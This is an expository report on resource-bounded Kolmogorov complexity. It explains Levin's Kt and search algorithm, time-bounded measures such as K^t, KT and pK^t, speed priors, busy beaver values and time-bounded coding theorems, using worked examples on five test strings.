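# Resource-bounded complexity, speed priors and logical depth

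## Program length and what it leaves out

The Kolmogorov complexity of an individual object, written as a string of bits, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the flips themselves can print them. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each arrived at the idea in the 1960s, and people have since used it to develop a theory of information, a definition of randomness and a formal account of how to learn from data.

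The definition ignores running time, so two programs of equal length count the same even if one finishes in a microsecond and the other takes billions of years. Resource-bounded complexity covers measures that also count time, or sometimes memory. Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Bennett's logical depth is roughly the time that an object's shortest programs take to produce it. Speed priors assign lower probability to whatever takes long to compute. All of these modify the plain theory, which this report explains first.

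### Programs, universal machines and K

A program is a finite string of bits. A universal machine is a fixed computer that can run any program. Given a description of another computer and an input for it, the universal machine produces the same output as that computer would. A computer running any general-purpose programming language is universal if it has unlimited memory.

Programs must be self-delimiting, or prefix-free, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. The machine reads bits one at a time with no end marker, so the program's own bits must show where it ends. A program that contains an arbitrary n-bit string and prints it must therefore also encode the string's length, which adds roughly 2 log n bits (logarithms here are to base 2). But if each program gets the weight 2 to the power of minus its length, the weights sum to at most 1, so lengths convert directly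 into probabilities. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits this prefix-free version to Leonid Levin, Péter Gács and Chaitin, in papers of 1974 and 1975.

With U for the universal machine and l(p) for the length of program p, the definition is

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x }.

By the invariance theorem, changing the universal machine U changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The proof in Grünwald and Vitányi's *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008) needs only a compiler. Suppose a Lisp program can run Java programs. Putting it in front of the shortest Java program for x gives a Lisp program for x, so the Lisp complexity is at most the Java complexity plus the compiler's length. The same argument works in the other direction. The constant may be thousands of bits, though, so a statement such as "this 50-bit string has complexity 31" means very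 little, and the theory is about how K grows as strings get long. The theorem also covers only program length, and its constant does not account for the change in running time that translation causes.

No program can compute K. Suppose one did, and it were 10,000 bits long. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least a million bits. The extended program would still be not much over 10,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print.

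We can approximate K(x) from above by running all programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length eventually reaches K(x), but there is no general way to tell when it has. Grünwald and Vitányi apply a line from Barron and Cover to this situation: "You know, but you do not know you know." We cannot tell because a shorter program may still be running and may later print x.

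### The Solomonoff prior

Solomonoff wanted a way to predict the next symbol of any sequence whatever. His idea, in its modern form, is to give the universal machine coin flips in place of a program and let it print for as long as it likes. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over every p that makes the machine print something beginning with x, leaving out any p that merely extends another one on the list. A program ten bits shorter than its rival gets 1,024 times the weight. To predict, divide: the probability that a 1 comes after x is M(x1)/M(x).

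The probability that the machine, fed random bits, prints exactly x and then halts equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. Levin and Chaitin proved this result, called the coding theorem, in the 1970s. It implies that a string with a great many long programs must also have a short one.

The case for M as a predictor rests on a property that Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, calls universality. For any computable probability distribution μ over sequences, M(x) is at least some fixed fraction of μ(x) for every x. So if the data come from μ, the predictions of M converge to those of μ with probability 1. The user doesn't need to know μ, only that it is computable.

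M is not computable. If it were, a program could print the sequence in which each next bit is the one with the lower probability under M. That sequence would be computable, so M should come to predict it almost perfectly, but each of its bits has probability at most 1/2 under M by construction. M(x) can still be approximated from below, just as K can be approximated from above, by running all programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one once its output is found to begin with x.

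### How long a short program can run

Both failures arise because short programs can run for a very long time and nobody can say in general how long. The busy beaver function S(n) measures how long they can run before halting. It is defined for the simplest Turing machines, which read and write 0s and 1s on an endless tape according to a table of n states. Some of these machines never halt when started on a tape of zeros. Among those that do, S(n) is the largest number of steps any of them takes.

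Tibor Radó introduced the function in 1962 as a simple example of something uncomputable. Anyone who could compute S(n) could decide whether an n-state machine halts by running it for S(n) steps and checking whether it has stopped, but Turing had shown that no algorithm decides halting. A computable upper bound on S(n) would also be enough to decide halting, so S must grow faster than every computable function.

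The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fifth is 47,176,870. Allen Brady, who had settled the fourth, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth value. The computer-checked proof covers 181,385,789 machines, thirteen of which needed individual proofs that they never halt. One of the thirteen runs chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop.

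One six-state machine halts only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps, a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reported that it is physically impossible to write such numbers out in standard notation. S(6) may be larger still. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, kept by the online collaboration behind the five-state proof, 608 essentially different machines remained undecided on 30 October 2026. At least one of them halts only if a simple-looking number sequence behaves in a way that mathematicians don't know how to rule out.

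Turing machines with five or six states are very short programs. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state tables, so 44 bits are enough to identify any one of them, and 56 bits are enough for six states. Some 56-bit tables halt at once and others run for 2↑↑↑5 steps, a difference that program length does not capture. With more states, the running time can depend on unresolved questions in mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and a 748-state machine whose existence means that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove the value of S(748).

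### What counts as fast

The later measures depend on a distinction between feasible and infeasible computation, and theorists usually draw the line at polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. At n = 100, n³ is a million steps, which take about a millisecond at a billion steps a second. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps would need about 40 trillion years on the same machine. The line is crude, since an algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial but impractical. Theorists keep it because running one polynomial-time algorithm on the output of another still takes polynomial time, and because the ordinary models of a computer can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown.

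A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs. More exactly, some polynomial-time algorithm computes f, but any polynomial-time algorithm that receives f(x), for a random x of length n, finds an input with the same output only with a probability that shrinks faster than 1 over any power of n. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, because the multiplication is easy and nobody has published a polynomial-time method for recovering the primes on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem, so results that depend on one-way functions are conditional, as is most of modern cryptography.

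A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin flips. Any such test accepts the generator's output and real coin flips with almost the same probability, and the gap shrinks faster than 1 over any power of the seed length. The definition is restricted to fast tests because a test with unlimited time could try every seed and see whether any of them gives the string. That search is impractical for a 256-bit seed, which has about 10^77 possible values. Cryptographers have proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

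### Five test strings

We compare the measures on five strings, each n bits long, where n might be about a million. Each estimate of K leaves out a constant for the fixed part of the program.

- **All zeros.** The program is a loop plus the number n, so K is about log n, or 20 bits for a million. It is less when n itself has a short description, as 2^20 does.
- **The binary digits of pi.** The program is a formula for pi plus the number n. K is again about log n, with a somewhat larger constant.
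- **The output of a pseudorandom generator with a short seed.** The program is the generator, the seed and n. If the seed has s bits, K is at most about s + log n, which for a 256-bit seed is under 300 bits.
- **Coin flips.** K is about n. There are too few short programs to go round: fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one in a thousand can lose more than ten bits.
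- **The halting table.** List all programs in order of length, and let bit i be 1 if program i halts and 0 if it runs forever. K is only of the order of log n.

The last estimate holds because the whole table can be recovered from how many of the n programs halt, even though its entries look like n separate facts, many of them very hard to establish. If we run all n programs in parallel until that many have halted, the rest never will, so their entries are 0. The count is at most n, so it takes about log n bits to write down. Grünwald and Vitányi give a related result for Ω, the probability that the universal machine halts when its program is chosen by coin flips. The first m bits of Ω determine which programs of up to m bits halt. Since the first n programs are only about log n bits long, about log n bits of Ω are enough to fill in the table.

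So K separates the coin flips from the other strings but barely distinguishes those strings from one another. The zeros, the digits of pi and the generator's output each have a K of at most a few hundred bits, plus constants, compared with a million for the flips. Yet their patterns are not equally easy to find. The pattern in the zeros is obvious. The digits of pi look like noise, but someone who suspects pi can confirm it in under a second by computing them. Someone who has the seed can produce the generator's output just as quickly, but without the seed, if the generator is a good one, no feasible procedure can even establish that there is a pattern.

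The halting table is different because the difficulty lies in producing the string at all. The short program has to run until every one of the n programs that will eventually halt has done so, which for large n takes longer than any computable function of n. A program that contains the table and prints it finishes in about n steps, but is n bits long. K measures the length of the short program and leaves out its running time.

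Whether this matters depends on what the measure is for. K is arguably fine as a definition of information content, since the generator's output contains only a few hundred bits. It is less clear that program length alone is enough for prediction. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a universe in which each state follows from the one before by a fixed rule plus some noise from a pseudorandom generator. Its entire history has a short program, so M would eventually predict it, including the noise. An observer inside that universe with ordinary computing power would predict the noise no better than by guessing.

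One remaining question is how to include running time in the measure, and how much the result then depends on the choice of machine. Time could enter as a penalty added to program length, a hard limit, a reduction in the probability of slow computations, or a separate quantity alongside K. The other question is whether a measure that includes time describes inference better than program length alone, both as people and learning algorithms carry it out and as an ideal reasoner should.

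## Levin's search algorithm and the Kt measure

Leonid Levin found a way to combine program length with running time while studying how fast a computer can search. His two-page paper *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) deals with problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. Given a string x, the task is to find a string y that has some property A(x, y). The length of y must be polynomially related to that of x, and a polynomial-time algorithm must be able to check A. Finding a proof of limited length is one example. Trying every possible y always works, but it takes exponential time.

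Levin devoted most of the paper to six such problems that are universal (now called NP-complete), meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every search problem. Levin also stated, without giving the proof, that every search problem has an algorithm as fast as any other, up to a constant factor and an added polynomial in the length of x. The idea came from Kolmogorov complexity. Levin later recalled noticing that constructions similar to Kolmogorov's also give an optimal search algorithm. According to Schmidhuber, Levin attributed similar ideas to Adleman.

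### The search in phases

The algorithm runs every program, but gives the shorter ones more time. In phase i, it runs each program p of length l(p) ≤ i for 2^(i − l(p)) steps. In phase 10, for example, a 10-bit program gets one step, a 9-bit program gets two and a 3-bit program gets 128. In phase 11, these allowances double. Whenever a program prints a candidate solution, the search checks it, counts the checking time against that program's allowance, and stops if the candidate is correct.

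Schmidhuber's version, FAST, leaves out the check and prints whatever the programs compute. He points out that it produces each computable sequence as quickly as the sequence's fastest program would, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on the sequence's length.

To find the cost, suppose first that every string of bits counts as a program. There are 2^l programs of length l, and in phase i each gets 2^(i − l) steps, so each length uses 2^i steps in total. Phase i covers i different lengths and therefore takes i · 2^i steps. Let S be the total for the first k phases. Subtracting S from 2S cancels most of the terms and leaves

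S = k · 2^(k+1) − (2 + 4 + … + 2^k) = 2^(k+1)(k − 1) + 2.

The search takes fewer steps when programs are prefix-free. Their weights 2^(−l(p)) then sum to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2^i steps, and k phases take at most 2^(k+1) − 2. For 30 phases, the total falls from about 62 billion steps to about 2.1 billion.

Levin's optimality result follows from this count. Suppose that some program of length l, given x, finds a solution, and that running it and checking its answer takes t steps. The search succeeds by the first phase k in which 2^(k − l) is at least t, so k is less than l + log t + 1. All the phases up to that one together take fewer than 2^(k+1) steps, which is less than 4 · 2^l · t. The search is therefore slower than the program by a factor of at most 4 · 2^l, ignoring the overhead of simulating programs. This holds for every program that solves the problem, including ones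 nobody has thought of. If polynomial-time algorithms for the NP-complete search problems exist, Levin's search is already one of them, at least on inputs that have a solution. (On inputs that have none, it runs forever.)

The factor is constant because it doesn't depend on x, but it grows exponentially with the length of the program. For a program of 1,000 bits (125 bytes), it is more than 10^301.

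### From the search to a measure

Levin's measure Kt assigns a string the lowest combined cost of any program that prints it:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log t(p, x) },

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that p prints x in phase i exactly when l(p) + log t(p, x) is at most i. So Kt(x), rounded up, is the number of the first phase in which x appears, and the search spends roughly 2^Kt(x) steps getting there.

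Time enters Kt as a logarithm because adding one bit to a program delays it as much as doubling its running time. The extra bit halves the program's allowance in every phase, so the program finishes one phase later. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps costs 20 + 10 = 30, and a 10-bit program that runs for 1,048,576 steps costs 10 + 20 = 30, so both finish in phase 30. If they print the same string, only the shorter one matters for K, but both give the same Kt cost. If the measure added the number of steps itself, the costs would be 1,044 and 1,048,586, and program length would hardly matter.

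The link between Kt and search time makes finding primes faster nearly the same problem as finding primes of lower Kt. If an algorithm constructs an n-bit prime in t steps, that prime's Kt is at most log t plus a multiple of log n. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) uses this to show that some n-bit prime has a Kt of at most about n/2. Conversely, if for every n there is an n-bit prime whose Kt is λ, Levin's search can construct one in roughly 2^λ steps.

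Changing the universal machine affects Kt slightly more than it affects K. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005) note in *Power from Random Strings* that a universal Turing machine can simulate t steps of another machine in about t log t steps, so the time term grows by log log t plus a constant. Since no n-bit string needs a program that runs for much more than 2^n steps, Kt changes by at most the order of log n. In some other models of computation, simulation slows a program by only a constant factor, so Kt changes by only a constant.

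Kt lacks an important property of K called symmetry of information. For K, describing x and then describing y with the help of x takes as many bits as describing the pair together, up to a term of order log n, and the order makes no difference. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits Ronneburger with proving in 2004 that this fails for Kt. One-way functions suggest why. If f is one-way and y = f(x), a description of the pair that starts with x can add y with almost no increase in Kt, but one that starts with y must account for the difficulty of inverting f.

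### The five test strings

The table gives approximate values for strings of a million bits, again without the constants for the fixed parts of the programs.

| String | K | Kt |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 20 | 40 |
| Binary digits of pi | 20 | 40 to 60 |
| Pseudorandom output, 256-bit seed | 276 | about 300 |
| Coin flips | about n | about n |
| Halting table | of the order of log n | n, up to logarithmic factors |

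Printing a million zeros takes about a million steps, which adds 20 bits to Kt. The fastest known methods for computing pi take only somewhat longer, and a method that takes n² steps adds 40 bits. The generator runs in polynomial time, so its running time also adds only a small multiple of log n. For coin flips, the best program is usually the one that contains the string and prints it. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives a lower bound of n − log n, which holds for a random n-bit string with probability approaching 1 as n grows.

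Only the halting table has a Kt much larger than its Kolmogorov complexity. Its short program runs for so long that even the logarithm of the running time outgrows every computable function of n. For large n, a program that simply contains the table has a much smaller sum of length and log time, about n.

A diagonal argument rules out anything far below that. Let d be the first m-bit string whose Kt is at least m, which Levin's phases will eventually identify. For each position in d, there is a program that computes d, then halts if the bit at that position is 1 and loops forever if it is 0. If m is a power of 2, a single number between m and 2m − 1 encodes both m and the position. These m programs are thus slightly longer than log m bits, and they all appear among the first n programs once n is m times a constant and a small power of log m. Since d can be read quickly from the halting table,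 the table's Kt is at least m minus a multiple of log n.

Kt thus groups the halting table with the coin flips, which is the right grouping for anyone with limited time. It still classes the pseudorandom string as simple. But Kt is the logarithm of a search time, so 300 isn't small in the way that 40 is. Levin's search would need about 2^300 steps, or 10^90, to find the seed by itself.

### How hard Kt is to compute

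Unlike K, Kt is computable. Every n-bit string has a program that contains it and prints it, so the search must produce the string by a phase not much later than n. Running the phases until then gives Kt in exponential time. The argument that K is uncomputable relied on a short program that looks for a complex string and prints it. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of such a program. Because the search takes exponential time, this logarithm is of order n, so there is no contradiction.

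No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can compute Kt, but most theorists expect that none can. One reason is that such an algorithm would distinguish the output of a pseudorandom generator, which has low Kt, from coin flips, which almost always have high Kt. Kt therefore cannot be computed in polynomial time if one-way functions exist.

Allender and colleagues came close to proving hardness without that assumption. They showed that the set of strings whose Kt is at least half their length is complete for EXP, the class of problems solvable in time 2 to the power of a polynomial. This means that every problem in EXP reduces to testing membership in the set. Since EXP is known to contain problems that no polynomial-time algorithm solves, ordinary polynomial-time reductions would prove that no such algorithm decides the set either. But their reductions use either nondeterministic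 guessing or small circuits, which can differ for every input length and may not be constructible by any fast algorithm. They also proved that the set is not complete under several of the ordinary kinds of reduction. Their results do show that a polynomial-time algorithm for the set would let randomized algorithms solve every problem in EXP without error in expected polynomial time, which hardly anyone believes is possible but nobody can rule out.

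Igor Oliveira obtained an unconditional result in 2019 by changing the measure. His version, rKt, allows the program to flip coins as long as it prints the string with probability at least 2/3. *Randomness and Intractability in Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that no randomized algorithm running in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n to the power of some polynomial in log n, can decide whether a string's rKt is below a given threshold. Such algorithms can't even distinguish strings with rKt below √n from those with rKt above n/2. If one could, there would be fairly small circuits for every problem that randomized algorithms can solve in exponential time. But it would also follow that those problems include one that provably needs larger circuits, which is a contradiction.

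Kt and rKt differ by at most a constant factor under the standard assumption that deterministic algorithms can replace randomized ones in exponential time. I think Oliveira can fairly call his theorem strong evidence about Kt, but it isn't a proof.

For Kt itself, the proven lower bounds are much weaker. Brandt (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, showed that no deterministic algorithm decides Kt in linear time, or in quadratic time on machines that can simulate one another with a constant slowdown. Goldberg and colleagues still list as open whether Kt can be decided in polynomial time. Their new bound concerns a nondeterministic version of Kt, in which a program may guess as long as it either produces the right string or reports failure on every guess. They prove that for some constant ε > 0, nondeterministic algorithms running in 2^(εn) steps can't certify both the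 yes and the no answers about this measure.

### Later search algorithms

Marcus Hutter published an algorithm in 2002 that replaces Levin's huge constant factor with 5 and also handles problems whose answers are hard to check. The user supplies any correct program for the problem, however slow. The algorithm then searches for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time bound, and meanwhile runs the program with the best bound found so far. Its total time is at most 5 times the bound of any program that has such a proof, plus a constant and the time needed to evaluate the bound. That constant is exponential in the length of the proof, so the algorithm still has a huge constant, but it is added instead of multiplied. The algorithm also can't use a fast program whose correctness and speed can't be proved.

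Schmidhuber instead tried to make the useful programs shorter. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, he starts from a probability distribution P over programs, and phase i tests every program p for up to 2^i · P(p) steps. Setting P(p) to 2^(−l(p)) gives Levin's schedule, while a better-informed P gives promising programs more time. His solver works through a sequence of tasks and lets new programs reuse solutions to earlier ones. If a stored solution already supplies 40 bits of a 60-bit program, reusing it speeds up the search by a factor of up to 2^40, though the bits needed to refer to it reduce the speedup. The search still has to find the other 20 bits, and the speedup depends on someone choosing earlier tasks whose solutions turn out to be useful.

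At a billion steps a second, the prefix-free version of Levin's search completes 50 phases in 26 days and 60 phases in about 73 years. A computer a million times faster would complete only 20 more phases in the same time. Filan and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's solver as a practical application of related ideas, but they call their own algorithms "impractical-seeming" and leave applications to future work.

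## Complexity under a fixed time limit, and its dependence on the machine

Kt allows any running time and adds its logarithm to the cost. The alternative is to fix a limit in advance and ignore every program that exceeds it. This gives

K^t(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x within t(n) steps },

where n is the length of x and t is a function such as n² or n³. Time within the limit is free, so K^t measures program length just as K does, but over fewer programs.

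Raising the time limit never excludes a program that was already allowed, so K^t(x) never rises as t grows. It starts at about n, the length of x, once there is time to copy out a stored string, and reaches K(x) when a shortest program has time to finish. For any computable limit, we can compute K^t by running every program of up to about n bits for t(n) steps, but this takes about 2^n · t(n) steps in total. For polynomial limits, Liu and Pass proved that estimating K^t is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist.

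### Where the fall comes

For the first million binary digits of pi, K^t falls while the time limit is still small. Suppose a method needs m² steps to compute the first m digits. Under a limit of 10^10 steps, a program can compute the first 100,000 digits this way but has to store the other 900,000. Under a limit of 10^12 steps, it can compute them all, and K^t falls to about 20 bits plus a constant. With the fastest known methods, the whole fall happens between n steps and n times a small power of log n. The pseudorandom string's K^t also drops, to about 276 bits, as soon as the limit covers the generator's running time. For coin flips, K^t almost always stays near n under every limit.

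The halting table's K^t falls to the order of log n only under a time limit that outgrows every computable function. The diagonal argument that showed the table's Kt to be high also applies to K^t, so under any computable limit, such as n², 2^n or even a tower of powers, K^t stays at n up to logarithmic factors once n is large.

Strings can also be much easier to compress than to decompress. Marius Zimand found a randomized algorithm that, given a string and a target length, produces an almost shortest description in polynomial time. *Optimal probabilistic polynomial time compression and the Slepian-Wolf theorem* (2018) points out that for some strings, no program can decompress the result even in the time given by the busy beaver function of half the string's length.

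Ball and Guan (2026), in *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space*, construct a generator that turns a short seed into an N-bit string in polynomial time T. Under a smaller time limit t, the string almost certainly has no description much shorter than N bits. The generator takes longer to run than the tests it fools, and it fools even nondeterministic tests, which can guess. If its output had a short description that worked within t steps, such a test could guess the description, run it and compare the result with the output. The construction assumes that some problems solvable in exponential time need exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits are nondeterministic. A verifier can use the string to check that someone is storing N bits, because anyone who deletes them can't regenerate them in time to answer questions about them.

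### Allender's KT

K^t depends on the choice of a limit. Kt needs no such choice, but its best program may run for exponentially long, so a claim that Kt(x) is small can be impractical to check even for someone who has the program. Eric Allender's KT avoids both problems. Its programs don't print the string. Given a position i, they return the bit at that position, and they can look up any part of their stored data without reading the rest:

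KT(x) = min { l(p) + t : p returns each bit of x within t steps }.

The formula adds the running time itself. This would make the measure useless if the program had to print all n bits, since that takes at least n steps, but computing a single bit can take far fewer. For the string of zeros, KT is on the order of log n. For pi, the known methods of computing one binary digit take time at least roughly proportional to its position, so they save nothing over storing the digits.

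KT is never much above n, so anyone with the program can check a claimed value in about n² steps by using it to compute every bit. KT is also polynomially related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the bit at position i from i, which makes it useful for studying circuits.

### Changing the machine

For K, changing the universal machine costs only the length of a compiler. Under a time limit, it also costs a slowdown. In the time-bounded invariance theorem, as *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* states it, there is a universal machine U such that every other machine M has a constant c with

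K_U^(c · t log t)(x) ≤ K_M^t(x) + c

for all x and all limits t(n) ≥ n. A program for M thus still works on U with c extra bits, but may need c · t log t steps. The factor log t arises because M can have any number of tapes, while U has a fixed number on which to keep track of them all. The theorem doesn't hold for every universal machine. One that spent 2^t steps on simulating t steps would be perfectly good for defining K, but not for K^t.

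K^t can change a great deal if we change the machine but keep the same time limit. For example, suppose a string consists of n/2 coin flips followed by an exact copy of them. A two-tape machine can print it in a small multiple of n steps from a program of about n/2 bits. A one-tape machine has to carry the copy along the tape a few bits at a time, which takes about n² steps. Under a limit of 10n steps, a program for the one-tape machine can't do much better than storing all n bits, so K^t is nearly twice as large as on the two-tape machine.

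The table shows how three slowdowns affect a program that took 2^20 steps (about a million) on the old machine. It leaves out the constants. The last column is for a prior that weights a program p by 2^(−l(p)) divided by its running time.

| Slowdown | Limit that K^t now needs to admit the program | Program's cost in Kt | Program's weight in the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| t log t | 21 million | up 4.3 bits | divided by 20 |
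| t² | 1.1 × 10^12 | up 20 bits | divided by about a million |
| 2^t | about 10^315,653 | up 1,048,556 bits | divided by about 10^315,647 |

The last two columns give the same change in different units, since dividing a weight by 20 is the same as adding 4.3 bits. If the new machine can copy stored data quickly, the Kt of a string of length n can't rise as far as the last row implies, because a program that contains the string and prints it limits Kt to about n + log n.

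A slowdown changes a prior because it reduces the weights of slow programs by a larger factor than those of fast ones. Dividing every weight by the same number would have no effect. In the previous section, a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps and a 10-bit program that runs for 2^20 steps both had a total of 30, counting length plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps. After a slowdown of t log t, the totals are 33.3 and 34.3, so the 20-bit program has twice the weight of the 10-bit one. After t², they are 40 and 50, and it has 1,024 times the weight. After 2^t, they are 1,044 and 1,048,586, the same as adding the number of steps on the old machine instead of its logarithm. So a choice of machine can amount to a choice of how heavily to penalize time.

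Conclusions about all polynomial limits still hold after a change between ordinary machines, because these machines simulate one another with a polynomial slowdown. Pi and the pseudorandom string have low K^t for some polynomial limit on all of them. The halting table's K^t stays high even after a slowdown of 2^t, because the result covers every computable limit. Coin flips also stay incompressible, because that result comes from counting programs and doesn't involve time. Kt is preserved only approximately, since a slowdown of t^k can multiply it by up to k. The value of K^t at one particular limit can change, as can the ranking of two hypotheses whose complexities are close. The row for 2^t also matters in practice, since the known general methods for simulating a quantum computer on a classical one take exponential time.

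### Likely strings and short descriptions

Some of the most useful theorems about K, including the coding theorem, are also in doubt once time is limited. In its general form, the coding theorem states that if a program that flips coins prints x with probability δ, then K(x) is at most log(1/δ) plus a constant. At most 1/δ strings can have probability δ or more, so we can list them and identify x by its place in the list. If δ is 2^−40, the place takes about 40 bits to write. But making the list requires running the program on every possible sequence of coin flips, which is 2^1000 runs if the program uses 1,000 flips.

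If a fast program samples x with probability δ, a time-bounded coding theorem would give x a description of about log(1/δ) bits that can be decoded in polynomial time. This is possible when the probabilities can be computed quickly, because the decoder can then locate x without the list. But some distributions may be easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to compute. In 2009, Luis Antunes and Lance Fortnow proved the theorem for K^t and Kt for all fast samplers, but only under a strong assumption about the circuits that exponential-time problems need.

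*Equivalence Between Coding and Complexity Lower Bounds* (Hu, Lu and Oliveira, 2026) shows that some such assumption is unavoidable for Kt. Suppose a fast randomized program prints the same n-bit string almost every time. We would expect the string to have a shorter deterministic description. But proving that such strings always have a Kt below n by more than any multiple of log n, even only for infinitely many n, is equivalent to proving EXP ≠ BPP. BPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Nearly everyone believes BPP is smaller than EXP, but nobody has proved it. EXP ≠ BPP is also equivalent to a stronger-looking bound of (n/δ)^ε on Kt, for every ε > 0 and again for infinitely many n.

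### Programs that flip coins

Allowing randomized descriptions reduces the difficulty. *Pseudodeterministic Algorithms and the Structure of Probabilistic Time* (2021) defines rK^t(x) as the length of the shortest randomized program that prints x within time t with probability at least 2/3. The related measure rKt has no fixed time limit and instead adds a penalty for running time to the program's length.

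Allowing randomness lowers the known bounds on the complexity of some primes. For every n, some n-bit prime has Kt at most about n/2, which is the best bound known. Lu, Oliveira and Santhanam proved that for every ε > 0, infinitely many primes have rK^t at most n^ε under a polynomial time limit, where n is the prime's length in bits. They built a generator that stretches n^ε bits to n bits and fools the polynomial-time test for primality at infinitely many lengths. Since roughly one in n of the n-bit numbers is prime, the generator must output a prime for some seed, and a short program can store that seed. The generator uses coin flips, but most runs on the same seed give the same output. Nobody knows how to prove the n^ε bound for every length n.

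A weaker version of the coding theorem holds for rKt. In *Optimal Coding Theorems in Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, Lu, Oliveira and Zimand (2022) proved without any assumption that if a fast sampler prints an n-bit string with probability δ, the string's rKt is at most about 2 log(1/δ), plus terms of order log n. One log(1/δ) covers the program's length and the other covers the logarithm of its running time. A randomized algorithm can also find the description in polynomial time. The factor of 2 is probably the best possible for descriptions that are this easy to find, because no such method achieves a smaller factor if some pseudorandom generators can't be broken much faster than by trying every seed.

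Less is known about rK^t, whose time limit rules out a long search. According to *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024), nobody has proved an optimal coding theorem for it under polynomial time limits, except for distributions whose probabilities can be computed in polynomial time.

### Shared coin flips and pK^t

The measure that recovers the full theorem is pK^t. Here a sender and a receiver both see the same random string w, and the sender then describes x with a program that can read w. pK^t(x) is the smallest k such that, for at least 2/3 of all strings w, some k-bit program prints x from w within the limit. Lu and colleagues show that if a sampler runs in time T and prints x with probability at least δ, then

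pK^t(x) ≤ log(1/δ) + O(log T)

for a limit t that is polynomial in T.

To see why, suppose the sampler outputs x with probability at least δ = 2^−40. The sender and receiver use w to choose a hash function, which turns each 42-bit number into a sequence of coin flips for the sampler. There are 2^42 such numbers, and each leads to x with probability at least 2^−40, so we expect at least four of them to produce x. If the hash function makes the sequences pairwise independent, the probability that none of them produces x is at most 1/4. With probability at least 3/4, the sender therefore has a 42-bit number to send, and the receiver hashes it and runs the sampler once to get x. Finding the number may take the sender exponential time, but pK^t limits only the receiver's time.

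Because the shared w is chosen independently of x, it doesn't help compress most strings, and the fraction that pK^t compresses by k bits is still of the order of 2^−k. For every string, pK^t(x) ≤ rK^t(x) ≤ K^t(x). Under standard assumptions about replacing randomized algorithms with deterministic ones, all three agree to within O(log n) if we allow a polynomial change in the time limit. I would therefore use pK^t to prove results now that probably hold for K^t too. However, x can't be recovered from its pK^t description without w.

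Removing the factor of 2 matters because log(1/δ) often appears in an exponent. Antunes and Fortnow had used their conditional theorem to show that a problem is easy on average for every fast sampler exactly when some algorithm solves it on each input x in time 2^O(K^t(x) − K(x) + log n), for polynomial t. Lu and colleagues proved this without assumptions, with pK^t in place of K^t. For a typical sample, K(x) is close to log(1/δ), so pK^t(x) − K(x) is only of order log n and the running time is polynomial. With a bound of 2 log(1/δ), this difference could be as large as K(x), and the running time would be exponential.

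Small differences in the time limit can also matter. In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) study algorithms that distinguish strings with a short description under a limit t from strings that lack one even under a larger limit. The descriptions can call on the polynomial hierarchy, an extension of NP to statements that alternate "there is" and "for all" a fixed number of times. If the larger limit is a power of t, the task is easy if and only if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, but if it is only t plus a polynomial in n, every problem must be easy in the worst case, and this condition is also sufficient. For large t, the added polynomial is smaller than the slowdown in the invariance theorem.

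### What one string tells about another

pK^t doesn't recover symmetry of information, the property of K that makes it irrelevant which of two strings we describe first. It follows from this property that x contains as much information about y as y does about x.

The proof for K again relies on a long list. Let k be the complexity of the pair (x, y), and suppose about 2^m strings, including y, form pairs with x of complexity at most k. Given x, we can list those strings and identify y with about m bits. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) pairs of complexity at most k, so at most about 2^(k−m+1) strings can have as many partners as x, and we can identify x among them with about k − m bits. Together the two descriptions take about k bits. But making the lists means running all programs of up to k bits, which takes longer than any polynomial time limit allows.

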